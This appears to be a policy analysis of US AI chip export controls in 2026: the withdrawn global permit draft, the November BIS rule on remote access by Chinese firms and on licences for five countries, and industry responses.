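Under the draft, companies would have needed American permission for "virtually all exports" of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). BIS's licensing office would have reviewed sales case by case. It would have considered how much computing power the buyer wanted and whether the buyer's government had an agreement with Washington, as Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*.

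The conditions depended on the size of the purchase. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a document under which a foreign company buying up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give Washington assurances. For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Reuters did not report the terms for orders between those sizes.

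Few buyers would have bought enough chips to trigger the investment condition. If a gigawatt can run 350,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, 200,000 of them would need a data centre of 400 to 570 megawatts. Reliance's planned site in India and Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia were that large. Poland had only about 5,000 advanced GPUs in early 2025.

The Commerce Department said on 5 March that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach they had taken with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. On paper, the draft was less strict than that approach. G42 and Humain had each received approval for only 35,000 chips after their governments promised enormous investments in the United States, though those approvals were the start of much larger plans.

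The draft also closely resembled the plan officials had discussed in April 2025, which combined worldwide licences with separate agreements between governments. Some officials had evidently kept working on the idea after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule.

### How the old objections applied to the draft

The draft had no tiers, so it would have removed the complaint that some allies were treated as second-class. Poland would have had the same formal status as Germany, but only because German buyers would have needed permission too.

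Most of the industry's complaints applied more strongly to the 2026 draft than to the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries, and small buyers elsewhere, from needing a licence. The words "virtually all" leave room for some exemption in the draft, but BIS would still have had to handle many more applications. Carnegie had already warned in 2025 that Washington had too few officials for that.

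The draft would also have done little to address Microsoft's main concern, that foreign customers wanted to know they could buy more computing power later. Under a cap, customers can at least plan around a known limit. Under case-by-case review, a cloud company might get far more chips than the old cap allowed, or none, and would not know until BIS answered.

### Why the Commerce Department withdrew the draft

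Bloomberg reported the draft's contents on 5 March, and the notice of withdrawal appeared eight days later, leaving little time for a public campaign like the four-month one against the Diffusion Rule. Neither Reuters nor Eastland named a company or foreign government that had objected to the draft. Nvidia and AMD had reason to oppose it, since they would have needed permission for nearly every foreign sale, and they may have objected privately.

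The government gave no reason for the withdrawal. An American official said only that the supposed rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". The best available explanation comes from a former official, who told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. This is an outsider's judgement, but it fits the disagreement in 2025, when some officials wanted worldwide licensing and David Sacks wanted American chips to spread.

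The department was sensitive to comparisons with Biden's framework. When Bloomberg's report appeared, the department promised not to return to that framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". But the system it was considering could have required more licences than Biden's. The department had dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule in May 2025 partly because the rule was "overly bureaucratic", and opponents could have said the same of the draft.

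### Closing the gap for rented chips

The November rule dealt with remote access by Chinese companies, a problem that neither Biden's caps nor the 2026 draft had addressed directly. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

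On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Senate had not passed it by November, so BIS used its existing power to control what buyers do with exported chips.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concluded that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

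The threshold equals about 760 H200s, or about 300 GB200s, which together use less than a megawatt. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as high, at 26.9 million TPP.

The threshold is also far below what a company needs to train a leading model. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, chips with a combined 12 million TPP would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule restricted training. BIS wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them, because it thought Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from both.

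The requirement can still apply when the chips are split between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that operate as a single system, sharing resources and work and copying data between them. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, even if its current owner had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers must check for indirect Chinese ownership.

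BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future shipments.

### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. That will make it easier to respond if smugglers move elsewhere, as Carnegie had predicted they would, but a company planning a data centre in a country neighbouring Vietnam or Malaysia cannot be sure the list will stay at five.

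Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need these licences. Their suppliers must file reports instead, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only the licences for the five countries, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, but its supplier will need one if the company plans to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers.

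This arrangement is much better for American hyperscalers than the Diffusion Rule, which let them place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. It is worse for some of their competitors from allied countries. Under Biden's rule, a Dutch or Japanese cloud company could have applied for the same worldwide status as an American one, but in the five countries it now needs licences that an American competitor does not. Patel and colleagues accused BIS in 2025 of serving the largest American cloud companies, and that criticism applies to this exemption at least as much as it did to the old percentage limits.

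### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in an unusual statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

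The statement followed a public argument between two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

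BIS may have named the Treasury because it wanted to share responsibility for a rule it did not entirely want, or the White House may have wanted to show that Bessent had won. Either way, government officials disagreed in November, as they had in March, but this time the disagreement did not stop the rule.

Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal helps explain the rule's timing but probably not most of its contents, because the rule runs to 132 pages, the House had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier, and Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited".

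### The end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS used the same document to remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. This abolished the worldwide licence requirement, several related exceptions and the control on advanced model weights. Officials were still undecided about model weights in May 2025.

Morrison Foerster found that BIS had kept a few parts, including the exception for chip manufacturing, which lets companies send chips abroad for certain stages of production. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of a rule that applies American export controls to chips made in other countries with American technology. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan could more easily have fallen outside BIS's control.

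BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is true of the caps, but in July 2026 BIS had relied on the rule's worldwide licence requirement to keep controlling chip exports to most buyers in the Emirates. Removing the rule changed little for buyers in Poland, India or Israel, who had been importing chips without licences all along. It did end the risk that a future official would start enforcing the rule.

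### Industry's response so far

Nvidia, which had attacked the Diffusion Rule on its first day, responded to the November rule by warning customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Nvidia had begun to limit this business before the rule came out, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

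Nvidia was in a poor position to lead a protest. On 17 November its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and compliance staff were to report directly to it. A Beijing technology analyst told China's state-run Global Times that the move might make Nvidia politically safer but also lead it to restrict itself and lose its competitive edge, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. The board also said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him on 23 November. It said information from the government had left it confident that he posed no security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

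Nvidia also had less reason to worry about its total sales, because its quarterly revenue had just risen 103% from a year earlier. The immediate cost fell more heavily on companies that rent out its chips. SemiAnalysis, the research firm of Patel and colleagues, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. Some of this business may resume once companies have licences, so the figure may overstate lasting losses.

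SemiAnalysis also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, slightly more than Malaysia's entire data-centre capacity. If the estimate is even roughly right, diversion was a far bigger problem than the Singapore fraud case suggested, and BIS's choice to require licences in the region is easier to defend.

The most specific objection so far has come from the law firm Morrison Foerster, which called BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Companies had good reason to think such business was lawful, because BIS had said for years that providing computing power remotely was not an export. The firm also suggested that the industry comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

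### Why the November rule went ahead

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft of February 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | About 150 under caps, 18 allies largely exempt | Nearly all, including allies | Five new countries, plus data centres anywhere with large Chinese customers |
| American cloud companies | At most 25% of AI computing power in Tier 2 and 7% in one country | Terms not publicly known | No licence in the five countries, but one needed to serve large Chinese customers |
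| Time to comply | 120 days | None set before withdrawal | Immediate for most new shipments, 90 days for existing Chinese business |
| Political timing | A week before Trump replaced Biden | Nine months after BIS dropped the caps | Days after Huang's resignation, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping |

Few governments had reason to complain because the list covered only five countries. Those five governments mostly asked for clarification or offered to cooperate, and Poland, India and Israel faced no new licence requirements. The European Commission had argued on behalf of all 27 EU members in 2025, but this time no EU country was on the list.

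The exemption for American companies probably mattered even more. Oracle and Microsoft had fought the Diffusion Rule because it limited where they could build. The November rule removes that limit, and they may gain customers from local cloud companies that are waiting for licences. They could still lose Chinese business, but a campaign to keep renting chips to Chinese companies would have been hard to win during the Megaspeed scandal.

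If Lutnick was worried about upsetting Beijing, Trump's planned meeting with Xi was a reason to delay. Pressure from Congress was a reason not to. Senators were considering bills to track chips and to let Congress review sales to China, and Morrison Foerster noted that many people expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's policy intensely.

Opponents also had much less time to respond than in 2025. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, though it allowed 30 days for some shipments already on their way. Trump had more than two years left in office, so companies that disliked the rule had to persuade the administration that had just issued it.
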